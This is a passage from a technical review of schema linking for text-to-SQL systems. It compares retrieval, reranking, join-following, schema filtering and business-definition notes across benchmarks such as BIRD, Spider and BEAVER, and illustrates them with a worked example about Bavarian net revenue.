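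To adapt the small embedding model, Zeng and colleagues chose tables and columns from the schemas and had a language model write a question that each selection could answer, without using the real names. They then trained the embedding model to place each question near the right documents and away from similar but wrong ones, mixing in labelled examples from the Spider and BIRD training sets. The adapted model was almost as good as two models more than ten times its size. On coded column names it was better than both, finding 31.4% compared with their 26.2%.

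The adapted model seems to have learned mainly how questions relate to schemas in general. When the researchers left all of BEAVER's documents out of training, recall on its tables still rose from 42.2% to 57.7%, slightly above the 55.4% with BEAVER included. An organisation might therefore get much of the benefit from a model that someone else has adapted. But column search remains weak, and even the best model in the table misses more than 60% of the columns needed from the largest schemas.

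### Why the set has to be complete

Recall@10 gives partial credit, but a query needs every column it uses. Suppose that search finds each necessary column with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that it finds all *n* of them is

$$\Pr(\text{all found}) = p^n$$

With *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 10, this is about 0.60, so the search misses at least one column for about four questions in ten. To find all ten columns for 95% of questions, it would have to find each column 99.5% of the time. The query for Bavarian net revenue, which is not unusually complex, uses nine columns from three tables.

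In practice, the chances of finding each table are not independent, and they fall as a question needs more tables. A question that needs six tables rarely mentions all of them. Zeng and colleagues' adapted model found 97.3% of the necessary tables when a question needed one, but only 38.0% when it needed six or more.

For this reason, many researchers report schema linking recall, the share of questions for which the system retrieved every necessary column. Rao and Gopinath use the equivalent measure for tables. On the smaller LiveSQLBench, they compared two methods that both found between 86% and 87% of the necessary tables in their first ten results. But one method retrieved every necessary table in its first 15 results for 86.2% of questions, while the other did so for only 77.1%.

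### Reranking the results

A search engine can prepare the documents' vectors in advance, because the embedding model processes each text separately. A reranker reads the question and one document together and scores the pair. Reranking tends to be more accurate but is much slower, so systems normally rerank only a shortlist. Agrawal and Indukuri found that reranking helped most with columns, whose documents are short, often abbreviated and similar across tables.

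Rao and Gopinath tested a general-purpose reranker with 8 billion parameters, which took about three seconds to score 100 tables. It could not recover a table that the initial search had left off the shortlist. On LiveSQLBench-Large, the first 100 search results contained every necessary table for only 51.7% of questions, so reranking could provide a complete set for at most that share.

For their own system, they trained a smaller reranker, with 560 million parameters, on each organisation's example questions and the tables that answered them. It scores all 971 tables in 1.9 seconds, so the system doesn't need a shortlist. The system combines these scores with those of a search model trained on the same questions. The table gives the share of questions for which the first 15 results included all the necessary tables.

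| Tables needed | Search alone | General reranker on 100 results | NIFT-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.9% | 80.3% | 95.6% |
| 2 | 18.0% | 63.9% | 91.3% |
| 3 or 4 | 4.1% | 30.6% | 77.2% |
| 5 or more | 0.0% | 18.4% | 76.3% |

The general reranker struggled partly because it had to find the right database among the 18 in the collection. When the system first narrowed the search to the likeliest databases, the general reranker, which needed no example questions, found the complete set of tables for 78.7% of all questions, compared with 85.6% for NIFT-SQL.

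The example questions also have to resemble real ones. On a newer version of BEAVER, Rao and Gopinath trained their models only on synthetic questions and tested them on questions from real users. In that test, the trained search model alone found the complete set of tables in the first 15 results more often than the full system did.

### Adding the tables that join the others

Some necessary tables do not resemble the question at all. Picariello and colleagues give the example "Which products did customer X buy?", for a database with these links:

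`customers` ↔ `orders` ↔ `order_items` ↔ `products`

Search is likely to find `customers` and `products` but may miss the two tables that connect them. The researchers' system therefore adds every table that shares a foreign key with one already found. It reaches `orders` from `customers` and `order_items` from `products`, which completes the path between the two.

The system follows keys in both directions. If search finds only `ord` for the Bavarian question, the system adds `cust`, because `ord` has a key that points to it, and `rfnd`, because it has a key that points to `ord`. In a larger database, dozens of tables might refer to orders, and this step would add them all. Picariello and colleagues found that following keys helped mainly when the initial search returned few tables and the system went only one link further.

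*SteinerSQL* (2025) describes a more selective method. It gives each link a cost *C* and looks for the cheapest tree *T* that connects all the tables already chosen, known as a Steiner tree:

$$\min_{T} \sum_{e \in T} C(e)$$

This would find `orders` and `order_items` without adding their other neighbours. But it would miss `rfnd` for the Bavarian question, because that table is not between `cust` and `ord`. Only the company's definition of net revenue indicates that the query needs refunds.

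A system can also learn which links to follow. *JoinGR* (De, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) starts from the tables closest to the question and passes some of each table's relevance score along its links. A small trained model uses the question to decide how much each linked table receives. On 121 BEAVER questions, the share with every necessary table in the first 15 results rose from 33.9% to 64.5%. With fixed rules in place of the trained model, the share reached only 40.5%, so most of the gain came from learning which links to follow.

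On BIRD, where 84% of the questions need only one or two tables, JoinGR scored 96.1%, about the same as the 96.4% for embedding search alone. Following joins helps when search misses needed tables, which rarely happens on BIRD.

All these methods rely on the links between tables, which many databases do not declare. The BEAVER schemas that Rao and Gopinath used contain no foreign keys. *SteinerSQL* also links tables whose columns have similar names and types, but this matching would probably miss a pair such as `FCLT_ROOM_KEY` and `MEET_PLACE`, the BEAVER columns that connect rooms with courses.

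### Searching with an invented schema

The names a model invents when it has no schema can be good search terms, even though they are useless in a query. For example, the invented query for Bavarian net revenue referred to `customers.state`, which is closer to a description of customers' region codes than "Bavaria" is.

In *CRUSH4SQL*, Kothyari, Dhingra and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 to generate the smallest hypothetical schema that could answer a question, then searched the real schema for each hypothetical column. For a question about club members "older than 18", GPT-3 generated a student table with an `age` column, though the word "age" does not appear in the question.

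Taking the best matches for each imagined column would fill the results with generic names such as `student_id`, which occur in many tables. The system instead selects a set *R* of *B* columns that score well together:

$$R = \arg\max_{|R| = B} \big(\text{coverage}(R) + \text{connection}(R)\big)$$

Coverage is high if every imagined column has a good match somewhere in the set. Connection is higher when the columns are in the same table or linked by a foreign key. The system also gives less weight to an imagined name that matches many real columns about equally well.

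Kothyari and colleagues tested this on merged versions of Spider and BIRD and on SocialDB, a data warehouse of social and economic statistics. The figures are the average share of necessary columns found for Spider and BIRD, and the average share of necessary tables found for SocialDB.

| Schema | Embedding search, 10 columns | CRUSH4SQL, 10 columns | Embedding search, 100 columns | CRUSH4SQL, 100 columns |
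|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, 4,502 columns | 77% | 83% | 96% | 97% |
| BIRD, 798 columns | 56% | 71% | 93% | 97% |
| SocialDB, about 18,000 columns | 49% | 58% | 76% | 75% |

The method helps most when the prompt has room for only a few columns. With 100 columns, ordinary search does almost as well on Spider and slightly better on SocialDB, although SocialDB has only 77 questions.

A wrong guess can also make the search return the wrong tables. Eben and colleagues describe a question about the home town of Amy Firth, whose details were in a table of student club members. The model guessed that there was a `person` table, and the search returned tables of employees and actors from unrelated databases. The correct tables ranked about 30th.

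In *Gen-SQL* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the model first writes a complete SQL query without seeing the schema. A program extracts the invented tables and columns and adds them to the question as search terms. The number of invented tables also determines how many real ones the system retrieves, with a margin for error. The model then writes a new query from the retrieved schema, and that query provides the search terms for another round. The process ends when the retrieved schema stops changing, or after five rounds.

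Shi and colleagues tested the steps separately with the open model Llama 3 70B, on BIRD databases they had merged into sets of 78 to 95 tables.

| Schema in the prompt | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 31.6% |
| Ten closest tables | 43.0% |
| Tables found with the invented query | 46.6% |
| The same, repeated for up to five rounds | 48.6% |

Most of the gain came from having any retrieval at all. On the original databases, which average seven tables, the full system scored 53.2%, so merging them lowered its score by less than five percentage points.

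### Letting a model choose the tables

A language model can also select the tables by reading the schema. *Rethinking Schema Linking* (Nahid, Rafiei and colleagues, 2025) has the model do this twice and combines the results. In one pass, the model chooses tables and then columns within them, which suits questions that name things, such as customers. In the other, it starts with columns, which suits questions about properties, such as an average amount.

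Reading a schema takes more computation as the schema grows. CHESS, an earlier system that has a model assess the columns one by one, made 78 model calls and processed about 340,000 tokens per question on BIRD, according to figures cited by Nahid and colleagues, and BIRD's databases are small. With thousands of tables, a system has to search for the relevant ones before a model reads them.

RASL, from Eben and colleagues at Amazon, combines the two steps. It splits the documentation into a separate entry for each table name, column name, column description and note on stored values, because a detail that gets lost in a long table document is easier to find in its own entry. A small model extracts keywords from the question, and the system searches for each keyword among each type of entry. For a question about Formula 1 races on Italian circuits, embedding search over whole tables ranked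 the `circuits` table about 24th, while RASL ranked it first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then reads the matching entries from the 50 top-ranked tables and chooses from those tables, and the system loads the full schema of each table chosen.

On a merged BIRD schema of 597 tables, RASL's first five choices included 97.5% of the necessary tables, compared with 68.3% for BM25 and 70.6% for CRUSH4SQL. Most of this lead came from the final step, in which the model chooses the tables, since RASL's search alone found 70.5%. When Eben and colleagues added the same step to CRUSH4SQL, it reached 93.4%.

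The remaining loss was small on BIRD, where RASL's SQL was 53.5% accurate, against 54.0% when the model received all the tables of the correct database and no others. The loss was larger on Spider, where accuracy was 64.5%, against 69.0%.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLink*, give the model more freedom. DeepSeek-V3 starts with the question, a list of all the table names, and the 30 or 100 columns closest to the question. In each of up to ten rounds, it can:

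- query the database for column names, keys or sample values
- describe a column that seems to be missing and search for it
- run a trial query, whose error message may reveal what is missing
- add columns to the set, or stop

For the Bavarian question, the model could look at a few values of `rgn_cd`, find BY and HH, and recognise them as German state codes, even if no document mentioned Bavaria.

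AutoLink found every necessary column for 97.4% of BIRD questions and 91.2% of Spider 2.0-Lite questions. Embedding search that returned a similar number of columns did so for 35.5% and 43.6%, and a reranker did so for 72.4% and 57.6%. On databases with more than 3,000 columns, AutoLink still found the full set for nearly 90% of questions, while the other methods fell below 40%.

Searching repeatedly improved recall more than exploring the database did. On Spider 2.0-Lite, recall fell from 91.2% to 84.5% when the model could not search again, and to 88.8% when it could not explore the database. But the final SQL was only 34.9% accurate, so most wrong answers came from questions for which the model already had every column it needed.

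### Recall, cost and documentation

The methods differ in what they need and what they find. The recall figures below come from different schemas and use different measures, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Reported recall | Work before writing the SQL | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search, best model | 78% of tables or columns in the first 10 (Zeng and colleagues) | One search | Readable names or good descriptions |
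| NIFT-SQL | All tables in the first 15 for 69% to 90% of questions | A search, and a score for every table | Example questions with known tables |
| CRUSH4SQL | 58% to 83% within 10 columns | One model call and several searches | Real names that resemble the imagined ones |
| RASL | 69% to 98% of tables in the first 5 | Two model calls and many searches | Detailed descriptions |
| AutoLink | All columns for 91% to 97% of questions | Up to ten rounds, about 8,000 to 21,000 tokens | Access to the live database |

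Gen-SQL is missing because Shi and colleagues measured SQL accuracy, not recall. It used about 2,300 tokens per question on merged Spider databases, including those used to write the SQL.

RASL's results show how much documentation matters. Its lowest recall, 69.1%, comes from Fiben, a financial database with only table and column names. When Eben and colleagues had a model write a description of every table, recall rose to 77.6%. But the descriptions used about twelve times as many tokens as all the names combined, and a model writing them from names alone can misread an abbreviation.

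The language models in CRUSH4SQL, Gen-SQL, RASL and AutoLink are all several generations old. Newer ones may generate better hypothetical schemas and choose tables more accurately. But Zeng and colleagues found that simple search is weak even with the recent Qwen3 embedding models.

None of these tests comes close to 10,000 tables. The largest schema, SocialDB, has 1,046, and there CRUSH4SQL found only 58% of the necessary tables within ten columns. AutoLink puts every table name in the prompt. Wang and colleagues expect that list to have fewer than 100 names for most databases. With 10,000 tables, the system would first have to search the list of names as well.

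## Is it better to show the model more of the schema or less?

A strong model usually does better with the whole schema, if it fits in the prompt. Filtering the schema removes columns that could distract the model, but sometimes also removes one that the query needs. In tests from 2024, filtering helped weaker models on balance but hurt stronger ones. Those tests used databases with about 76 columns on average. Much larger schemas often have to be filtered anyway, so the remaining choice is how strictly to filter them.

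### What a filter can remove

Suppose that the company with the Bavarian orders has a database of 200 columns. The query for net revenue uses nine of them, so in a prompt that lists all 200, 95.5% of the columns are irrelevant. This share is the false positive rate. For *r* relevant and *i* irrelevant columns in the prompt,

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{i}{r + i}$$

Irrelevant columns do the most harm when they look relevant, as with a second `status` column for deliveries or a second amount column that includes tax.

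A filter can cause errors too. The manager's question doesn't mention order status, so a filter might drop `ord.sts`. The model then can't exclude cancelled orders, even if the prompt contains the definition of net revenue. Its query runs and returns 1,020 euros instead of 820.

Leaving out a column the model needs is riskier than including extra columns it can ignore, because the model can only guess at a column that is missing from the prompt.

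### A test of twelve models

The main controlled test is *The Death of Schema Linking?* by Maamari, Abubaker and colleagues (2024). They compared 12 models of the time, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 1.5 Pro and a version of GPT-4o they had fine-tuned for this task. The questions were a tenth of BIRD's development set, and every schema fit in every model's prompt.

The experiment simulated a perfect retriever to measure distraction alone. A program read the necessary columns from each gold query and put all of them in the prompt. It then added random irrelevant columns until they made up a set share of the total, at ten levels from 0% to 99%. At 99%, there are 99 irrelevant columns for each necessary one. When a database had too few columns, the program took some from other databases.

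Accuracy generally fell as the share of irrelevant columns rose, and it fell most for the models that were weaker at writing SQL. The gap between the best and worst models grew from about 14 percentage points with no irrelevant columns to about 28 points at the highest share.

This experiment probably understates how much irrelevant columns distract the model in a real system. Most randomly chosen columns are unrelated to the question and easy to dismiss, but the irrelevant columns that a real filter lets through tend to resemble the necessary ones.

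Maamari and colleagues then replaced the simulated retriever with four real filters, each using a language model. Two judged every column separately, while the other two chose tables and then columns within them. One filter of each type also kept columns that matched keywords.

| Schema in the prompt | False positive rate | Irrelevant columns for each relevant one | Schema linking recall |
|---|---|---|---|
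| Full schema | 94.62% | 17.6 | 100% |
| Column by column, with keywords | 82.08% | 4.6 | 90.36% |
| Column by column | 67.23% | 2.1 | 88.77% |
| Tables, then columns, with keywords | 19.85% | 0.25 | 83.00% |
| Tables, then columns | 9.79% | 0.11 | 77.44% |

Recall fell each time the filter was made stricter. The strictest filter removed almost all the irrelevant columns, but for more than a fifth of the questions it also removed at least one column that the gold query used.

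Filtering the schema reduced accuracy for the most capable models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and the specially trained GPT-4o. It improved accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, Mixtral 8x22B and DeepSeek Coder V2, and made little difference for GPT-4o-mini.

### Why stronger models lose from filtering

A short calculation shows why. Let *R* be the filter's recall and *A*<sub>kept</sub> the model's accuracy on questions for which the filter kept every necessary column. If the query always fails when a column is missing, overall accuracy is

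$$A_{\text{filtered}} = R \times A_{\text{kept}}$$

Recall is therefore a ceiling. With the strictest filter, even a model that never made a mistake would answer only 77.44% of the questions correctly. Filtering beats the full schema only if

$$A_{\text{kept}} > \frac{A_{\text{full}}}{R}$$

For the strictest filter, 1/*R* is 1.29, so the cleaner prompt has to raise accuracy by 29% on the questions that survive. A model that scores 60% with the full schema would have to reach 77.5%, while one that scores 30% would have to reach only 38.7%. The weaker model also has more to gain, because irrelevant columns cause more of its errors.

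The calculation assumes that the filter fails equally often on easy and hard questions. It probably fails more often on hard ones, many of which the model would have got wrong anyway. Losses should therefore be smaller than the formula predicts, and the measured losses were smaller. Maamari and colleagues tested their three best models with and without filtering in a complete system they built, which adds fuller descriptions to the prompt, writes several candidate queries, corrects errors and chooses the most consistent answer.

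| Schema in the prompt | GPT-4o, further trained | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full schema | 67.35% | 60.54% | 59.18% |
| Tables, then columns | 62.58% | 55.78% | 56.46% |
| Column by column | 55.78% | 55.10% | 54.42% |

With the strictest filter, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 62.58%. It would have fallen to 52% if the filter's misses had been spread evenly and the cleaner prompt had not helped. These percentages are out of 147 questions, so each model answered between four and seven fewer questions correctly with that filter. A difference of this size could be due to chance for any one model, though accuracy fell for all three.

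The column-by-column filter in the last row kept every necessary column more often than the strictest filter did, yet it reduced the number of correct answers by more, between 7 and 17, so recall does not explain its result. It also let through about two irrelevant columns for each relevant one, but the full schema contains far more irrelevant columns and still produced more correct answers. GPT-4o lost the most, possibly because its extra training used only prompts that contained every necessary column.

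The system given the full schema had 71.83% accuracy on BIRD's test questions, which ranked first at the time. When a schema is too large for the prompt, Maamari and colleagues recommend ranking the columns and including as many as fit.

### Perfect selection and real selection

Earlier in 2024, Floratou, Psallidas and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite result in *NL2SQL is a solved problem... Not!* They tested GPT-3.5 on KaggleDBQA, a benchmark whose 17 tables and 246 columns fit in the prompt. The model was 22.7% accurate with the full schema. Accuracy rose by 7% (apparently percentage points) when the prompt included only the tables and columns in each gold query, but by only 2% when it included every column of those tables.

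However, a real system can't consult the gold query. Floratou and colleagues also tried two automatic filters, one using embedding search and one in which the model chose the columns. Both gave lower accuracy than the full schema. The two studies therefore disagree less than it seems, since both found that removing only irrelevant columns helps and that some real filters reduce accuracy overall. In the Microsoft test, the filters reduced accuracy even with a weak model, perhaps because they were simple.

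Selecting columns from the gold query also gives away part of the answer. Floratou and colleagues had two people read the 272 questions in KaggleDBQA, and at least one of them marked 112 as ambiguous. In more than a third of those, the wording could refer to more than one part of the schema. For example, "Where is the most dangerous area?" could refer to the column `Location` or to `LSOA`, a small statistical area. If the prompt contains only the column from the gold query, the model cannot choose the other one.

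Some of the benefit of perfect selection therefore comes from resolving ambiguity rather than reducing distraction. The same applies to Maamari and colleagues' simulated retriever when it added few or no irrelevant columns. No real filter could match these results consistently, because it cannot determine which column the benchmark's author meant.

A good filter can still work better than the full schema. *Extractive Schema Linking for Text-to-SQL* (2025) describes a model trained to choose columns and adjusted to favour recall. On Spider, its selections led to more accurate SQL than the full schema. On one variant of the benchmark, a version of the filter worked better than supplying the exact columns of the gold query, because it also indicated each column's role in the query. But Spider's databases are small and have readable names, which makes filtering easier than on BIRD.

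### Using the full schema and a reduced one

A system can use both the full schema and a reduced one. *RSL-SQL* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used the full schema to decide what the reduced one should contain. The model read the full schema and listed the columns that seemed relevant. It then wrote a draft query, and a program added every column named in that draft to the list. If the draft was correct, the reduced schema therefore contained all the columns needed to answer the question.

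With GPT-4o on BIRD, the model's list included every necessary column for 84.74% of questions, and the columns from the draft SQL query did so for 90.48%. Combining the two raised this to 94.32%, with an average of 13 columns, down from 76. The gold queries need fewer than five on average.

The table shows how many of BIRD's 1,534 development questions each version answered correctly, calculated from the reported percentages.

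| Schema in the prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Full schema | 962 | 902 |
| Reduced schema | 955 | 916 |
| Reduced schema with added notes | 998 | 946 |
| Model chooses between the full-schema query and the last one | 1,019 | 971 |

Removing five-sixths of the columns made little difference by itself. GPT-4o gave seven fewer correct answers, and DeepSeek, a much cheaper model, gave 14 more. Most of the benefit came from using the freed space in the prompt to describe each remaining column in words, and from adding the model's own list of likely conditions and SQL keywords. Describing every column of the full schema would have exceeded some models' input limits.

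In the last step, the model compared the query from the full schema with the one from the reduced schema, together with their results, and chose one. Cao and colleagues describe the net benefit of filtering as *y* − *x*, where *y* is the number of wrong answers it corrects and *x* is the number of right answers it makes wrong. Choosing between the two queries recovers some of the answers that filtering made wrong, but it requires extra model calls and a full schema that fits in a prompt.

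### Do longer descriptions cause hallucination?

The amount of text about each table may matter, as well as the number of tables. In *Balancing Content Size in RAG-Text2SQL System*, Gurawa and Dharmik (2025) tested this with 719 questions on 54 tables from Spider. They wrote one document for each table, used embedding search to retrieve three documents per question, and had SQLCoder-8B, a small model specialised in SQL, write the query. They repeated the test with seven versions of the documents.

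| Version | Table definition | Example rows | Description in prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | As in Spider | None | No |
| 2 | Uniform format | None | No |
| 3 | Uniform format | One | No |
| 4 | Uniform format | Two | No |
| 5 | Uniform format | None | Yes |
| 6 | Uniform format | One | Yes |
| 7 | Uniform format | Two | Yes |

The example rows were SQL `INSERT` commands, which show what kind of value each column holds. The search engine's scores for the three retrieved tables were further apart with the prose descriptions, which the researchers took as a sign of better retrieval. But the generated SQL's similarity to the gold queries and the share of queries that returned the right result both rose from version 1 to version 4, which did best overall, and fell clearly at version 5.

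Gurawa and Dharmik's results don't establish their conclusion that longer prompts made the model hallucinate more. When the researchers added example rows, the documents grew longer, but the queries became more similar to the gold ones. From version 4 to version 5, they changed two things at once by adding prose and removing both example rows.

Versions 4 and 7 make a better comparison, since they differ only in the prose. Version 4 did better, so the prose probably hurt performance in this system. But no version added other text of the same length, so the test can't show whether the cause was the prose's length or its content.

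The search step may also have contributed. The search engine gave the three tables widely spread scores, but it may still have retrieved the wrong ones. The prose changed each document's vector and could have changed which tables reached the model. Gurawa and Dharmik did not measure how often the three tables included the necessary ones, so some apparent hallucinations may be retrieval failures.

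Their definition of hallucination is also broad, counting any difference from the gold query in the choice of tables, columns or operations. Most of the mismatched columns were extra ID columns, which exist in the database and, as the researchers acknowledge, did not make the answers wrong. The drop in matching results is better evidence of harm, but it does not show that the model invented more names.

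This study does not support any specific token limit for retrieved documents, though some readers have taken from it the advice to keep each one to a few hundred tokens. The abstract mentions "key thresholds", but the only threshold in the results is the step between two versions of the documents, and the researchers never give it as a length in tokens. Dave and colleagues also recommend balancing the amount of retrieved content in deployment, which is reasonable as a general aim.

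The effect may also be specific to small models. Gurawa and Dharmik expect a better model to cope with more detailed documents. In Cao and colleagues' test, removing the column descriptions from the reduced prompt lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for GPT-4o and 1.4 for DeepSeek. When Maamari and colleagues removed fuller descriptions, hints and a plan for the output together, GPT-4o lost four correct answers out of 147, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost none and Llama 3.1 405B gained one.

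### Larger databases and newer models

Company databases can be far larger than those in BIRD. Floratou and colleagues describe one at Microsoft with 2,281 tables and 1,600 views (stored queries that behave like tables), which together have almost 115,000 columns.

Spider 2.0-Snow is between these extremes, with an average of more than 800 columns per database (*APEX-SQL*, 2026). Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) used it in *EviLink* to test filtering with recent open models.

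Several valid queries can answer the same question using different columns. For example, a query can calculate customers' spending from payment records or by adding up item prices and delivery charges. A schema filter that assumes the first approach may remove the columns needed for the second.

EviLink therefore has a model propose up to four ways of answering the question and choose tables and columns for each. If *n* of the *M* proposals use a column, the system treats the column's true chance of selection, *p*, as uncertain and calculates how likely it is to exceed one half:

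$$p \sim \text{Beta}(n+1,\ M-n+1), \qquad c = \Pr(p > 0.5)$$

The system keeps every column with *c* of at least 0.85. With four proposals, a column that appears in all four has a *c* of 0.97, so the system keeps it. A column that appears in only three has a *c* of 0.81, so a model checks it against descriptions, sample values or trial queries. If the check is inconclusive, the system keeps the column.

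For the Bavarian question, all four proposals would probably use `rgn_cd`. If one took revenue from a monthly summary table instead, only three would use `rfnd.amt`, and the system would check that column before deciding.

Using GLM-5.1, EviLink found every column in the reference query for 90.15% of 518 questions, compared with 83.20% for RSL-SQL and 81.85% for APEX-SQL. About two-thirds of the columns it kept were irrelevant, so it is much less strict than the strictest filter Maamari and colleagues tested.

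To test whether this produced better SQL, Zheng and colleagues gave each system's selection to the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, on 80 questions. They also gave it an "oracle schema" containing exactly the tables and columns in the reference query. The model answered 35 questions correctly with EviLink's selection, 34 with the oracle schema and 33 with APEX-SQL's selection. With the other six systems' selections, it answered between 25 and 29 correctly.

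EviLink's lead of one question is too small to show that its selections are better than the oracle's. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the oracle may be too narrow, because the model may try a different valid approach that needs other columns. That is plausible, and would be another reason not to filter too strictly, but this test is too small to confirm it. Even perfect filtering would leave most of the model's errors in place, since it still got 46 of the 80 questions wrong when the prompt contained exactly the columns of the reference query.

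Zheng and colleagues also report SQL accuracy and both kinds of error for 95 questions whose reference queries come unchanged from the benchmark. TA-SQL, Qu and colleagues' method, takes columns from a draft query.

| Source of the schema | False positive rate | Questions with every reference column | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EviLink | 71% | 87 | 41 |
| APEX-SQL | 52% | 78 | 40 |
| ReFoRCE | 46% | 34 | 36 |
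| RSL-SQL | 76% | 72 | 35 |
| DSR-SQL | 73% | 85 | 34 |
| LinkAlign | 91% | 65 | 32 |
| AutoLink | 91% | 81 | 31 |
| TA-SQL | 25% | 38 | 28 |

ReFoRCE's selections contained every reference column for only 34 questions, but the model answered 36 correctly, so at least two correct answers came from selections that lacked a reference column. Recall therefore doesn't strictly limit accuracy when a question has more than one valid query. ReFoRCE's selections also led to more correct answers than five of the other selections did, although *APEX-SQL* had dismissed them as unsuitable for writing SQL because of their low recall.

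AutoLink had the opposite problem of selecting too many columns. It kept every reference column for 81 questions, but more than 90% of the columns it selected were irrelevant, and the model answered only 31 questions correctly. Irrelevant columns seem to distract this 2026 model too, though it is fairly small and ran without written reasoning. Neither the share of questions with every reference column kept nor the share of irrelevant columns predicts accuracy closely. DSR-SQL's selections were similar to EviLink's on both measures but led to seven fewer correct answers.

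Zheng and colleagues didn't test a prompt with the full schema on either set of questions, so their results can't show whether filtering was worthwhile. EviLink used 123,300 tokens per question to choose the columns, and APEX-SQL used 574,530. If a column's name, type, description and sample values take up 50 tokens, a complete schema of 800 columns takes up 40,000. For a database of average size, a model that can handle a prompt of that length could therefore read the whole schema using fewer tokens than either method used for filtering. However, the largest databases raise the average, and their schemas may be too long for the model.

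How much a filter keeps also depends on the model that runs it. Given the same instructions to keep anything doubtful, GLM-5.3 kept every reference column for 96.5% of questions, but only a quarter of the columns it kept were relevant. Just over half of the columns Qwen3.8-27B kept were relevant, but it kept every reference column for only 73.3% of questions.

Filtering is less reliable on large schemas, where it is most needed. For schemas of up to 91 columns, EviLink kept every reference column for 98% of questions, and AutoLink did so for 99%. For schemas of more than 505 columns, the figures were 88% for EviLink, 74% for RSL-SQL and 32% for AutoLink. Wang and colleagues, who developed AutoLink, had reported nearly 90% on even larger databases. Both figures for AutoLink may be correct, because the two tests used different models, questions and reference columns, but a filter's published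 recall doesn't reliably predict how well it will work on another database.

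## How much do business definitions and notes on the data add?

In most tests, adding a few lines about what the data means raises accuracy by 8 to 23 percentage points, even when the model already has every table and column name it needs. Software can recover part of this information from the database, but someone in the organisation has to write down the rest, which consists of decisions such as what counts as revenue.

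### What correct names leave open

Even if the prompt lists `cust`, `ord` and `rfnd` with all their columns and the model joins them correctly, the model can still get Bavarian net revenue wrong in three ways. The correct result is 820 euros.

| Open point | Mistake | Result | Where the answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the database store "Bavaria"? | Searches for 'Bavaria' | Empty | In the values of `rgn_cd` |
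| Which orders count? | Includes cancelled orders | 1,020 | Partly in the values of `sts` |
| Do refunds reduce revenue? | Ignores refunds | 900 | In the company's own rule |

A program can look up the region codes and find BY, a step known as value linking or value grounding. It can also list the order statuses, but the list does not show that the company excludes cancelled orders, and the rows do not show whether refunds belong in the figure.

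### BIRD's notes

The BIRD benchmark provides such facts in short notes, called evidence, that come with many of its questions. Li and colleagues sorted these facts into four kinds, and a question can need more than one kind.

| Kind | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value illustration | 70.1% | 'POPLATEK TYDNE' stands for weekly issuance |
| Numeric reasoning | 24.5% | The eligible free rate is free meals divided by enrolment |
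| Domain knowledge | 23.6% | A haematocrit level above the normal range means `HCT >= 52` |
| Synonym | 7.2% | "Female" means `gender = 'F'` |

In the original 2023 tests, the notes raised GPT-4's accuracy from 34.88% to 54.89%. They raised human experts' accuracy by almost the same amount, from 72.37% to 92.96%, so even skilled people could not work out everything from the question and the database alone.

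Two later studies tested newer systems without the notes. *SEED* (Yun and Lee, 2025) ran several published systems with their usual models, and *Companion Agents* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ran three of them on one model, qwen-plus. The systems included CodeS, an open model trained to write SQL, and DAIL-SQL, which relies mainly on well-chosen example queries.

| System and model | Without notes | With notes | Gain in points |
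|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS, GPT-4o-mini | 54.7% | 63.0% | 8.4 |
| RSL-SQL, GPT-4o | 54.5% | 65.8% | 11.3 |
| CodeS-15B | 44.4% | 55.4% | 11.0 |
| DAIL-SQL, GPT-4 | 35.5% | 56.3% | 20.9 |
| CHESS, qwen-plus | 47.8% | 62.1% | 14.4 |
| RSL-SQL, qwen-plus | 52.0% | 64.7% | 12.7 |
| DAIL-SQL, qwen-plus | 39.5% | 57.9% | 18.4 |

DAIL-SQL gained most in both studies. CHESS gained less, probably because it already finds some of what the notes contain when it searches the database for relevant values and descriptions. The overall accuracy of 39.5% for DAIL-SQL is doubtful, because it is higher than the accuracy for each of the three groups of questions it combines (easy, moderate and hard). Those three figures imply a total of about 33%, which would make the gain larger.

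The notes helped more on hard questions than on easy ones. With qwen-plus, they raised RSL-SQL's score by 10 points on BIRD's simple questions and by 19 on its most challenging ones.

### What a wrong note costs

Yun and Lee checked the notes for all 1,534 BIRD development questions. They found errors in 105 (6.84%), and another 148 questions had no note. BIRD's annotators recorded a note only if the query used outside knowledge, so some of the 148 may not need one.

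One faulty note, for a question about trading cards with restricted status, gives the condition as `status = 'restricted'`, but the database stores 'Restricted' with a capital letter. A query that follows the note returns no cards. Other notes contain wrong calculations, the wrong column or a long list of irrelevant codes.

When Yun and Lee corrected the 105 faulty notes, CodeS-15B answered 57 of the corresponding questions correctly, up from 47. Those ten extra correct answers raise its score on the whole development set by less than one percentage point. Faulty notes could do more harm in an organisation, where many questions may rely on the same definition and an error in it would affect them all.

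Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?*, mentions that the BIRD team has since released a revised development set, so the count of 105 applies to the earlier version. Errors in BIRD's gold queries are a separate problem.

### Do the notes give away the answer?

Nan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DIVER*, object that BIRD's notes often contain pieces of the gold query. One question asks for the highest eligible free rate for school pupils in Alameda County. The note gives the rate as `Free Meal Count (K-12)` / `Enrollment (K-12)`, and the gold query contains that exact expression. The model only has to filter by county, sort the results and keep the first. The researchers compared the words of every note in the development set with those of its gold query and found heavy overlap.

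They then tested three sizes of CodeS in a setting without this leakage.

| Size of CodeS | Trained and tested with notes | Trained with notes, tested without leakage | Trained and tested without notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 50.5% | 34.8% | 38.5% |
| 3 billion | 55.0% | 40.4% | 43.4% |
| 7 billion | 57.2% | 41.7% | 45.2% |

The models trained with notes lost about 15 points. They did three to four points worse than models that had never had notes, so they had apparently learned to rely on the notes.

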